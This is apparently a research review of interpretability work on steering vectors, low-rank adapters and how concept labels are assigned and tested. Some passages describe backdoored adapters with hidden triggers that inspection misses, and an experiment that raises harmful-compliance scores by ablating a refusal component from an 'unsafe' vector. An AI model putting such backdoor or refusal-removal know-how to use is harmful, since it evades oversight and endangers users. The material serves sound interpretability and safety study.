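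Even if a model does represent caution as a direction in the layer we care about, a vector we trained to produce caution may not be that direction. The hypothesis that concepts are directions doesn't imply that every useful direction is a concept.

### A constant vector can have a conditional effect

The layers after the intervention are not linear. Write F for everything the model computes after the point where researchers add v. For small α,

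F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + αJ(h)v

where J(h) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to h. Because J depends on h, the same v has a different effect on every prompt.

The same edit can change a neuron's output for one input but not for another. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(z − 3), and v raises z by 2. When z starts at 0, the output is 0 both before and after the edit. When z starts at 4, the output rises from 1 to 3.

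The best case study of this problem is also some of the best evidence for the linear view. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, wanted to know how fine-tuned models pick up facts that their training data never states. For example, researchers can train a model on the distances from "City 12345" to various other cities, and afterwards it can say that City 12345 is Tokyo. They studied four tasks in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google:

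- **Risky or safe:** the model learns to always pick the risky option (or always the safe one), and the test is whether it can describe its own attitude to risk.
- **Locations:** the model learns distances and compass directions from an unnamed city, and the test is whether it can identify the city.
- **Functions:** the model learns the outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3x + 2, and the test is whether it can describe the function.
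- **Risk backdoor:** the model learns to choose riskily when a trigger is present and safely otherwise, and the test is whether it can report that it has a backdoor.

They trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on the MLPs, either in every layer or on the down matrix of a single layer. The single-layer adapters did as well as the all-layer ones or better, except on the backdoor task, where both did badly on the test. On functions and locations, the all-layer adapters barely generalized, probably because they overfitted.

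Wang and colleagues then recorded the vector that each single-layer adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They left the backdoor task out of this comparison. For every other task, nearly all pairs of the 40 vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1. A rank-64 adapter can add vectors in 64 independent directions, but these adapters added them along roughly one. So an adapter's effect can be much simpler than its nominal rank suggests.

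Cosines don't measure length, so this result doesn't show whether the adapter adds the same amount each time. To test that, Wang and colleagues averaged the adapter's output into one vector and added it regardless of the input. On the functions task, this produced the same kind of generalization, though less reliably than the adapter. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, which did at least as well as the adapters on all three tasks other than the backdoor.

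This is a real simplification. Someone who began with a rank-64 adapter and a puzzling behavior now has a single vector to explain.

### Reading the vector

Wang and colleagues read such vectors with the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's final matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens. For the vector that made the model choose safely, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and "reductions", words for "reduce" or "less" in Chinese, Kannada and Russian, and the apparently unrelated "clarinet". They checked layers 20 to 29 by hand and found readable vectors in many of them.

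The Tokyo vector was unreadable. Its top tokens included "teger", "URI", "engender" and "arrer", and nothing on the list was related to Tokyo or Japan. The top score was 0.072, only slightly below the safety vector's 0.08, so a reader couldn't tell from the scores that only the safety vector's list was meaningful. Wang and colleagues report that the vectors for the other tasks were unreadable too. An intervention can therefore have the simplest possible form and work well, yet a reader may learn nothing about its function by inspecting it.

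An unreadable token list from the logit lens doesn't prove that a vector has no meaning, because the lens skips all the later layers. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) gives an example from vectors that control whether a model refuses requests. One vector trained for Gemma 2 2B pointed towards fragments such as "httphttps". When the researchers passed it through the value and output matrices of attention heads that mattered for its effect, some of the results pointed towards "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never". This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because they chose which of the top 20 tokens to display and sometimes had to flip a vector's sign to get readable ones. Still, it shows that a vector may become readable only after the point where researchers add it.

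Wang and colleagues propose that the base model already represents the concept, that other parts of the model use this representation, and that training simply finds it. This would explain why training on distances helps with other questions about Tokyo. For locations and functions, an obvious guess at the vector is the model's average activation on the real name, such as "London", minus its activation on the code name. Adding this difference works well in early layers.

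On the functions task, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to the obvious ones. Each was no closer to the obvious vector for its own function than to those for other functions. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random seeds, the five vectors also had low cosine similarity to one another.

If training recovered the model's own direction for "divide by four", we would expect each run to produce roughly the same direction. Later layers might turn the different vectors from separate runs into the same internal state. The hypothesis would then be true of those layers, but the trained vector alone gives little evidence for this.

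### How a fixed vector can implement a backdoor

On the backdoor task, Wang and colleagues added one fixed vector to the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. The model then chose correctly on almost 100% of new examples of the same kind, making the risky choice only when the trigger was present. One might have expected a fixed vector to make it always risky or always safe.

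Attention can explain this. The last token's query q scores each earlier position by its dot product with that position's key k. Leaving out normalization and position encoding, adding v changes the score to

(q + W_Q v)·k = q·k + (W_Q v)·k

where W_Q is the query matrix. The extra term is large only at positions whose keys point the same way as W_Q v. If those are the positions of the trigger, the vector in effect makes the last token look for the trigger. When there is one, attention copies information from it. When there isn't, the added term has nothing to find. The condition is in the frozen model's response to the text, and nobody would discover it by examining v alone.

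To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries with those from the unmodified model. When they did this in every layer, the backdoor stopped working. This supports the idea that attention patterns carry the condition, though the researchers call the evidence preliminary. They didn't identify which heads respond to the trigger or what those heads copy. The model couldn't report that it had a backdoor, and neither could the version with a LoRA adapter.

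Refusal vectors seem to work differently. Cheng and colleagues froze all attention patterns as they were without steering, so that a vector could change only the values attention moves between tokens, not how strongly tokens attend to each other. Steering lost 8.8% of its effect on average across three models. When they froze the values, it lost 64%. Two vectors can therefore have the same form but act through different parts of attention, so researchers need to investigate each one separately.

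### Which rank-one adapters act like steering vectors

Since most components of a rank-one adapter don't write directly to the residual stream, a fixed write direction b need not produce a fixed shift there. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* (2026) works out when it does in linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax that normally turns scores into weights. The output at position t is

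W_O Σ (q_t·k_s) W_V h_s

where the sum runs over positions s, W_V is the value matrix and W_O is the output matrix.

We can add a rank-one update with read direction a and write direction b to one matrix at a time. On the output matrix, the update adds a multiple of b. On the value matrix, it adds W_O b times Σ (q_t·k_s)(a·h_s). In both cases, the text affects how much the update adds but not the direction, so the result is similar to steering.

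On the query matrix, however, it adds

(a·h_t) Σ (b·k_s) W_O W_V h_s

Updating the query or key matrix shifts the output by a mixture of whatever the frozen model extracts from the text, so the direction of the shift depends on the text. The paper's experiments confirm this pattern, and query and key updates also needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect. When all the attention matrices were trainable, their updates interacted, so the combined effect was not the sum of the separate effects.

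The result is weaker for the value matrix because real models have many attention heads. A rank-one update there gives each head its own piece of b, and each head weights its piece according to its own attention pattern, so the total can point in different directions on different texts. Strictly, a rank-one update acts as a steering vector with variable strength only when it is applied to the output matrix or the MLP's down matrix, and only within its own layer.

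### Above rank one, the components are arbitrary

With a rank-two adapter, it's natural to treat the two rows of A as two detectors and the two columns of B as what they add. One could collect the texts that make each detector fire, then give each a label. But the model uses only the product BA, and for any invertible matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

The factors MA and BM⁻¹ give exactly the same adapter as A and B, so *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* concludes that it makes little sense to interpret the raw components of an ordinary LoRA adapter above rank one.

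Suppose x₁ measures how formal a text is and x₂ measures how much it is about law. Let A be the identity matrix and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). This gives two clean components with obvious labels. The first measures formality and adds (2, 0) for each unit of it, and the second measures legal content and adds (0, 1) for each unit.

Now let M have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying out gives a different pair of components:

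| | Reads | Adds per unit | Fires on x = (3, 1) | Contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first | x₁ | (2, 0) | 3 | (6, 0) |
| Original, second | x₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Rewritten, first | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 0.5) | 4 | (4, 2) |
| Rewritten, second | x₁ − x₂ | (1, −0.5) | 2 | (2, −1) |

Both versions add (6, 1) in total, and they agree on every other input. But someone who studied the rewritten version would label its components something like "formal legal writing" and "formal but not legal". No experiment on the whole adapter could show which labels are right, because the two versions are the same function.

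Ablating one component doesn't solve the problem. Without its first component, the original version adds (0, 1) to this input, while the rewritten version adds (2, −1). Each ablation accurately measures the removed component, but the choice of components is an accident of training. Weight decay, which penalizes large entries in A and B, narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because the penalty stays the same under any rotation M.

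A rule such as using the singular value decomposition of BA can restore uniqueness. If the nonzero singular values all differ, it gives a set of directions that is unique up to sign. But it requires the directions to be at right angles, and we have no particular reason to think that concepts are. It is safer to compare whole products, as *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) does. The subspaces that the adapter reads from and writes to are also the same under every choice of M.

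At rank one, the problem almost disappears. M is then a single nonzero number m, which turns a and b into ma and b/m. This rescales the two vectors, which is harmless, and flips both their signs if m is negative. The sign matters in practice because flipping it turns the texts with the highest a·x into those with the lowest, so a researcher who collects examples from only one end may miss half of what the component does. Apart from the sign, what a rank-one component reads and writes is well defined, which is an advantage over higher ranks.

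That answer is about one particular trained adapter. Training again might produce a different product BA, with its own perfectly well-defined a and b.

### The argument that steering vectors are never unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behavior can never single out one steering vector. Their proof starts from the approximation above, in which the output changes by αJv. The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Pick any such v₀ other than zero. Then for every number β,

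J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv

so v + βv₀ has the same effect as v. Changing β gives infinitely many vectors, and almost all of them point in a different direction from v.

The algebra is correct, but it needs a nonzero v₀ in the null space of J, which may not exist. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of the activation. There are many more tokens than entries, so J can have full rank, in which case its null space contains only zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the effective rank is usually lower, meaning that many directions have very little effect on the output. This is plausible, but a long enough vector in one of those directions will still change the output.

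J also depends on the prompt, which is a bigger problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same outputs on all prompts and at all strengths, so v₀ has to lie in the null space for every prompt. These null spaces could each be large and still have no direction in common. For example, models such as Llama and Qwen rescale the final activation to a standard length before computing the scores, so a small push along h at the last layer has almost no effect. This makes h a null direction, but h differs from prompt to prompt, so it can't serve as a fixed v₀.

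The proof also applies only to steps small enough for the linear approximation to hold, but steering vectors can be very long, as Shih and colleagues' function vectors were.

### Do the experiments show it?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v as the mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts and added it at the middle layer. They compared adding v with adding v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random vector orthogonal to v, and used other models to score the resulting text. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and treated anything under 0.2 as negligible.

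With ten random choices of v⊥, the average gap was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. But v⊥ had length one, and the formula for v doesn't rescale v to the same length. If v were ten units long, adding a vector of length one at right angles would turn it by less than six degrees. We would expect such a small change to make little difference whether or not J has a null space.

The gaps also weren't always negligible. With 50 random directions, the average gap was 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen, 0.27 for sentiment in Llama and 0.24 for politeness in Llama. In a test on different kinds of prompt, the gap reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation, which should normally make d smaller.

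They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations, which is the direction along which they vary most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54, where they point partly in opposite directions, to 0.32, yet the scores of the resulting texts differed by less than 0.27. But similar scores could also mean that neither vector has much effect on the trait. Ruling that out requires comparing each vector with no steering.

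As evidence for a large null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath report an effective rank of 57–63 out of 4,096 dimensions in Llama and 116–139 out of 2,048 in Qwen. These are ranks of the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, which measures how activations vary naturally. The proof is about J, which measures how outputs respond to changes in activations, and the two can be completely different. If the output is h₁ + 5h₂ and h₂ is zero on every prompt, the covariance shows no variation in h₂ even though the output is most sensitive to it. Also, 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 dimensions around their mean, so with one activation per prompt, this method would find a huge "null space" in any large model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified the link to J.

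Their most direct test measured the model's raw output scores, this time with v⊥ the same length as v. The table gives the rounded distances between sets of output scores. The last column is calculated as √(a² + b²), where a and b are the first two numbers in each row.

| Model and trait | v against no steering (a) | v + v⊥ against v (b) | Random vector against v | √(a² + b²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
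| Qwen, formality | 44 | 41 | 58 | 60 |
| Qwen, sentiment | 68 | 63 | 86 | 92 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 166 | 164 |
| Qwen, politeness | 53 | 53 | 73 | 75 |
| Qwen, agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 97 | 100 |
| Llama, formality | 119 | 64 | 137 | 135 |
| Llama, sentiment | 88 | 62 | 101 | 107 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 227 | 239 |
| Llama, politeness | 117 | 99 | 144 | 153 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120 | 85 | 128 | 147 |

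Adding v⊥ moved Qwen's outputs 85–105% as far as steering did, and Llama's 54–84% as far, so v⊥ is not in the null space. If it were, the second column of numbers would be close to zero. For truthfulness in Qwen, v⊥ had a larger effect than steering, 118 against 113.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that the v⊥ distances are 27–53% smaller than those for a random vector, but this gap is roughly what we would see if v⊥ were an ordinary direction. v⊥ is added to v, while the random vector replaces v, so the random vector's distance also includes the loss of v's effect. If the effects of v and the random vector are at right angles, and the random vector is exactly as powerful as v⊥, that distance should be √(a² + b²), where a and b are the sizes of the two effects. This prediction is within about 7% of the measured value in nine of the ten rows.

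### How much non-uniqueness is left?

Even so, Venkatesh and Kurapath are right that changing a trait with a vector doesn't prove that the vector is the model's direction for that trait. A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion without any assumption about the rank of J.

Suppose the only evidence about v is one score for each of 100 test prompts. If we change v by a small vector δ, the score on prompt i changes by about gᵢ·δ, where gᵢ is the gradient of that score. To first order, all the scores stay the same if δ satisfies the 100 equations gᵢ·δ = 0. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the solutions form a subspace of at least 3,996 dimensions, and the tests can't detect small changes to v in any direction within it, to first order.

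Measuring more of the model's output can narrow the range of steering vectors v that fit the evidence. The full set of output scores gives tens of thousands of numbers per prompt instead of one, and may well determine v completely. A test of politeness alone leaves most of v undetermined, so a different v might produce the same politeness while changing something that nobody measured.

The same reasoning may explain part of what Wang and colleagues saw when they changed the random seed. They started each vector as a random vector of length one and used no weight decay, so training would not have removed any part of the starting vector that had no effect on the training loss.

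Vectors from different training runs can have low cosines with each other either because the runs found different ways to do the job or because a shared useful part is mixed with unrelated leftovers. For example, if each run found the same useful vector u plus its own unrelated leftover twice as long as u, the cosine between any two results would be about 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Averaging the vectors from many runs would help distinguish the two cases, since it would keep a shared u and cancel most of the leftovers.

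For refusal, the evidence suggests that vectors found by different methods work largely through the same mechanism. Cheng and colleagues obtained three vectors, one as a difference of means and two by training, and their pairwise cosines were only 0.10–0.42. They then identified which connections between the model's components carried each vector's effect. These sets of connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and the set found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Random sets twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect. They could also set at least 85% of each vector's entries to zero without losing most of its effect, and the remaining entries overlapped across methods more than expected by chance.

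That is a much better reason to talk about a refusal mechanism than the success of any one vector. It also took a lot of work on the later layers, and Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, so other concepts may not behave as well. Yao and colleagues argue that anyone who attributes a geometric property to more than one training run should show that it is stable across seeds and runs. The directions of the vectors for functions fail this test. Rank-one adapters need to pass it too. Their read and write directions are well defined within one run, but a concept label means much more if another run produces a component that deserves the same label.

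## Does a concept label say what it does?

Even a component that turned up in every training run would need a name before anyone could use it to explain the model, and the name could be wrong. Researchers take concept labels from four main places, and each kind of label describes something slightly different:

| Where the label comes from | What it describes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The data behind the vector | The difference the researchers wanted to capture | Everything else that differs between the two sets of examples |
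| The nearest tokens | The words the vector points towards | What the later layers do with the vector |
| The texts on which the component fires most | When the component fires | What it causes, and any text outside the corpus |
| A judge's reading of steered outputs | How the answers changed | Effects on other prompts or at other strengths |

A label that describes when a component fires may not describe what the component causes. A rank-one adapter has separate read and write directions, and its training doesn't require them to represent the same concept. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adapter that fires on the word "Norway" and makes the model write "rage, hate, destroy". Someone who looked only at the texts on which it fires would call it a Norway component. Ward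 and colleagues labeled their reasoning adapter from the texts on which it fires.

### Nearest tokens can spell almost anything

A language model converts an ordinary prompt into a sequence of vectors, one stored vector (an embedding) for each token. Researchers can instead train the vectors directly, without changing the model's weights. The resulting continuous prompt is another kind of small trained intervention. An obvious way to read one is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with it.

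Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether this reading needs to have anything to do with the prompt's function. They picked a target text in advance and trained a prompt p to minimize the sum of two terms:

loss = (error on the task) + γ · ‖p − t‖² / L

Here t is the row of embeddings for the target text, L is the text's length in tokens, and γ is 0.01. The first term trains the prompt to solve the task, and the second keeps the prompt close to a text irrelevant to the task.

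Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, with five classification tasks and 62 target texts. Of these texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text corpus. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same lengths without the second term. They repeated everything with three random seeds.

| Task | Accuracy without a target text | Accuracy with one | Word overlap with the target |
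|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, two classes (SST-2) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1% |
| Movie reviews, five classes (SST-5) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs (TREC) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1% |

On four of the tasks, the trained prompts matched the chosen text with at least 94% word overlap and lost at most about 2% of their accuracy. Overlap that high usually means one wrong word. TREC was the exception, with 86% overlap and a 2.3% loss. One prompt for the five-class movie task read as a line of C++ code and still scored 50.5%.

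Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five correct descriptions of each task and trained prompts to read as those. The average loss was 1.6%, about the same as for the irrelevant texts, so a true label was no easier to attach than a false one. The loss from false labels was smaller in bigger models. On SST-2, it fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Only very short prompts were hard to match to a chosen text. With four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60%.

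This is possible because a region of vectors maps to each token. Suppose two tokens have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vectors (3, 2.9) and (3, −5) both map to the first token, although they point more than 90 degrees apart. A continuous prompt enters before the first layer, so the entire network can turn differences within one region into different behavior.

The experiment shows that an intervention can work well even when its nearest-token label is arbitrary. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could sell a prompt for ranking résumés that reads as a harmless description but discriminates against a minority group. But they optimized their prompts to mislead, and started training from the embeddings of the target text, so we can't infer from their result how often the label is wrong for prompts trained without that aim. Nobody trained the vector for safe choices in the previous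 section to point towards "cautious", so its token list is better evidence than any of these 62 texts.

### The texts on which a component fires

Labels from top-activating texts depend on which texts the researchers searched. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model. A neuron's top sentences could suggest one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. The illusion also affected weighted combinations of neurons, and a read direction is such a combination. It arose partly because common text datasets cover only a narrow range of the sentences people could write, so a label needs testing on a second dataset.

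But a label could pass that test on every corpus and still be wrong about what the component causes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two things separately for SAE features. They first used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each feature's write direction points towards most strongly. A feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly boosted the feature. They then took the token from the list that ranked highest in the model's predictions and computed

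P = (1 − r/V) · p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the boost minus P without it.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in total. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way around. Few features scored high on both.

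One feature in layer 8 fired on "primary". When the researchers boosted it hard, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero, but boosting it made the model write coherent text about a girl's hair. Even the rare features with two high scores could mislead. One fired on "contact", but boosting it made the model repeat "lenses". Later layers apparently use such a feature as information about the current word and predict what usually follows. The label "contact" therefore correctly describes when the feature fires but poorly describes what it causes.

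Both scores were low in the middle layers, but features there can still affect the output, since steering tends to work best in those layers. The output score depends on the probability of one token, so it would probably be low for a feature that changes the tone or subject of a whole answer.

### AxBench

In AxBench, published in January 2025, Wu and colleagues compared many methods, including the linear probes that detected concepts well but steered badly. The concepts came from the automatic labels of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the model under study wrote 72 that didn't. The detection test also had harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

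To test steering, the researchers drew ten general instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. They used half of the instructions to pick the best strength and the other half to score it. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the judge's three ratings, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the combined score 0.

These are the averages over the four layers that Wu and colleagues reported:

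| Method | Detecting (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The two SAE rows are the clearest evidence that detecting a concept and causing it are different. In the first, the researchers used the feature automatically labeled with the concept. In the second, they ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the training examples. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

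The word-counting classifier in the table reached 0.914 without using the model's internals, so a direction's detection score above 0.9 may show little about how the model represents the concept.

ReFT-r1 is the method that Wu and colleagues recommend, and the only one that trained one direction to do both jobs well. It learns a vector w of length one. For each token's activation hᵢ, the detection value is ReLU(hᵢ·w). During training, the method averages the k largest detection values in the text, calls the average m, and adds the same amount of w to every token:

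hᵢ ← hᵢ + m·w

Training makes responses with the concept more probable and shrinks the detection values outside the top k. The direction therefore has to both respond to the concept and produce it. This gives its label some support for both roles, which a probe's label lacks.

AxBench is a better test of a label than reading a list of texts, but it has limits. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes it for including many very narrow concepts and for sampling its instructions rather than designing them to test particular concepts. Its scores also don't directly measure unwanted changes. A vector that adds baseball to an answer could get full marks even if it also made the answer more flattering, as long as the text stayed fluent and relevant.

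### What changed after AxBench

Prompting no longer leads the benchmark. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, noticed that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount at every token. They trained a ReLU steer in every layer to reproduce the changes a prompt causes. At layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, it scored 0.871 and prompting scored 0.731. In the larger model, the scores were 1.120 and 1.075. The scores improved because the concept was more strongly present in the answers, though in the smaller model the answers also became noticeably less relevant. Each of these steers has a read direction and a separate write direction, so an accurate description needs two labels per layer.

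*HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to produce the steering intervention from a written instruction. It had already scored slightly higher than prompting, with 0.742 and 1.091 on the same two layers.

Fixed vectors are also stronger than AxBench suggested. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues' trained steering vector averaged 0.026. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a single-layer vector with nearly the same objective, and it scored 0.504 and 0.633, so the low figure probably reflects the original setup. Gröger and colleagues put a fixed vector in every layer of the smaller model and scored 0.867, compared with 0.914 for a rank-8 LoRA adapter. They used shorter answers and different instructions, so these two scores can be compared with each other but not with the AxBench ranking.

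Higher steering scores don't make labels more accurate, though. Two studies of SAEs are more relevant to labels because they examined whether poor steering came from the SAE features themselves or from researchers picking the wrong features for each concept.

Arad and colleagues removed features with low output scores and reran AxBench on the larger Gemma model. The average rose to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, which they describe as a two- to threefold improvement over Wu and colleagues' published scores. Arad and colleagues' own rerun without the filter gave 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the scores for rival methods include all concepts. These results are good evidence that output scores predict steering, and weaker evidence that SAEs match the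 other methods.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had put on their own posts in 11 question-and-answer forums on Stack Exchange, covering subjects such as cooking, law and sports. They measured the share of a post's tokens on which each feature fired, and predicted a tag when that share passed a threshold. After dropping rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the best matches between features and tags, up to 50 per forum.

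On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. Surprisingly, steering got only modestly worse when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering by output score and chose features and labels by detection alone.

This result may be compatible with that of Arad and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Jørgensen and Hansen's labels are topics, and a text about baseball usually continues to be about baseball. If a feature carries that topic to later layers, boosting it should make the model write more about baseball. But the word "contact" is rarely followed by another "contact". So a label for when a feature fires may often be a decent guess about what it causes if the label is a topic, but often won't be if it is a single word.

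Two problems weaken the comparison with LoRA. Prompting also did better with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is an easier concept than many in AxBench, and nobody reran LoRA with those labels. The judge was also unreliable. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave several answers a zero for presence of the concept even though they clearly matched the label.

### Generating texts and testing whether they identify the concept

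A search for top-activating texts can find only what is in the corpus. De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write such texts. The copy receives a direction v and writes a short passage, which the researchers run through the original model. The reward is the highest cosine between v and the original model's activations at any token. Training needs no human labels, and anyone can check a passage by running the model on it.

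To test whether the passages reveal a vector's concept, the researchers gave eight of them to another language model and asked it to pick the concept from ten candidates. They used 334 difference-in-means vectors for AxBench concepts and 119 vectors that they trained to change a model's behavior or persona. The generator had not trained on either kind.

| Texts shown to the judge | AxBench vectors | Behavior vectors |
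|---|---|---|
| Generated passages | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Top passages from 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Answers from a model steered with the vector | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| New texts known to contain the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Passages from the untrained generator | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| Generated passages for a different vector | 0.0% | 4.0% |

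(A natural-language autoencoder is a pair of models, one of which describes an activation in words while the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description.)

Guessing would score 10%. The last two rows are the important controls. If the judge could find the answer from the candidates alone, or if the generator wrote passages that suited almost any concept, passages for a different vector would also have scored well. They didn't, so the passages carry information about the particular vector.

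Picking the right concept from ten candidates is still much easier than writing an accurate label. A vector that combined medical language with a tendency to refuse would pass if "medicine" was on the list and no other candidate fit nearly as well. The passages also show what activates a direction, not what adding it causes. For the AxBench vectors, the judge identified the concept from generated passages more often than from the steered model's answers, and for about one vector in seven it couldn't identify the concept from those answers.

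De Schamphelaere and colleagues then tried the method on 48 rank-one adapters with planted backdoors, for which they knew both labels in advance. Each adapter had a trigger and a payload, the short list of words that the adapter made the model write. The trigger was an ordinary word such as "violin" in 32 adapters and a three-digit code in the other 16.

For the word triggers, 85% of passages for the write direction contained a word from the payload, and 69% of those for the read direction named the trigger. When the researchers scored the passages against another adapter's payload, at most 2% matched. For the codes, passages matched the payload 21% of the time and never matched the trigger, although these adapters fired on 95.3% of new prompts with the right code. An adapter can evidently respond to a very precise trigger that this method can't recover from its read direction.

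The 69% figure is also somewhat inflated. A direction and its opposite give different passages, and the researchers counted only the sign whose passages named the trigger more often. Someone who didn't know the trigger couldn't make that choice. With both signs pooled, the figure is 35%.

Strong examples can also make a label too narrow. When a language model wrote labels for SAE features from the generated passages, the labels covered only 38% of the new texts on which the features fired. Labels written from ordinary corpus texts covered 71%. The generator is rewarded for maximizing activation, so it tends to write similar passages and leave out the more varied texts that activate the feature less strongly.

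### Splitting a vector into parts

People usually label a difference-in-means vector according to the two datasets used to compute it. If one dataset holds unsafe answers and the other safe ones, they call the result an "unsafe" vector. But the subtraction captures every consistent difference between the datasets. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the vector's separate parts and labeling each one by what it does.

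They paired each activation from the positive dataset with the most similar one from the negative dataset and subtracted the negative activation from the positive one. This gave them many small steering vectors instead of one average. They then trained an SAE with just 16 features on these differences, so that each difference was roughly a sum of about four components. They steered the model with each component, and a language model compared the steered and unsteered answers to ten instructions and wrote a label.

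Hiramatsu and colleagues then tested the labels on new instructions, which most labeling methods don't do. They steered the model on 128 other instructions, and a judge rated from 0 to 2 how well each answer fitted the label. They kept components that were relevant to the dataset and averaged above 1, and dropped near-duplicates. Between two and seven components remained in each of eight settings (two datasets, two models and two layers).

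A vector derived from medical questions broke down into parts such as cell-signaling terms, medical treatments, research findings and diseases. The "unsafe" vector contained parts for hacking, explosives and disinformation. Another part of it made the model describe requests as illegal or unethical, which is close to the opposite of what the label suggests.

To compare the components with the whole vector, the researchers had a judge name the main new concept in each steered answer and measured how similar the names were across instructions. The components were more consistent on average in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth, the whole "unsafe" vector mostly produced text about cyberattacks. A label taken from the datasets would be "unsafe" at every layer, but the vector's effect at that layer was much more specific.

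Some of the extra consistency came from the filter, since keeping only components that match their labels favors consistent ones. Hiramatsu and colleagues checked this by applying the same filter to randomly chosen differences from the training set. In most settings, the SAE still gave more usable components and more consistent ones than the random differences did.

The vector can also be divided in other ways. When the researchers used singular value decomposition on the same medical data, they got some similar parts but also ones labeled climate change, neural networks and mental health. A label can accurately describe a component's effect even if the model doesn't divide the vector that way.

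The best test of the labels was to use them to make a prediction. If the "unsafe" vector contains a part that makes the model reject requests, removing that part should make the vector better at getting harmful answers. Hiramatsu and colleagues removed the rejection component from the steering vector, using the same operation that directional ablation applies to the activation. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures how far a model complies with harmful requests.

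| Model and layer | No steering | Whole "unsafe" vector | Rejection part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
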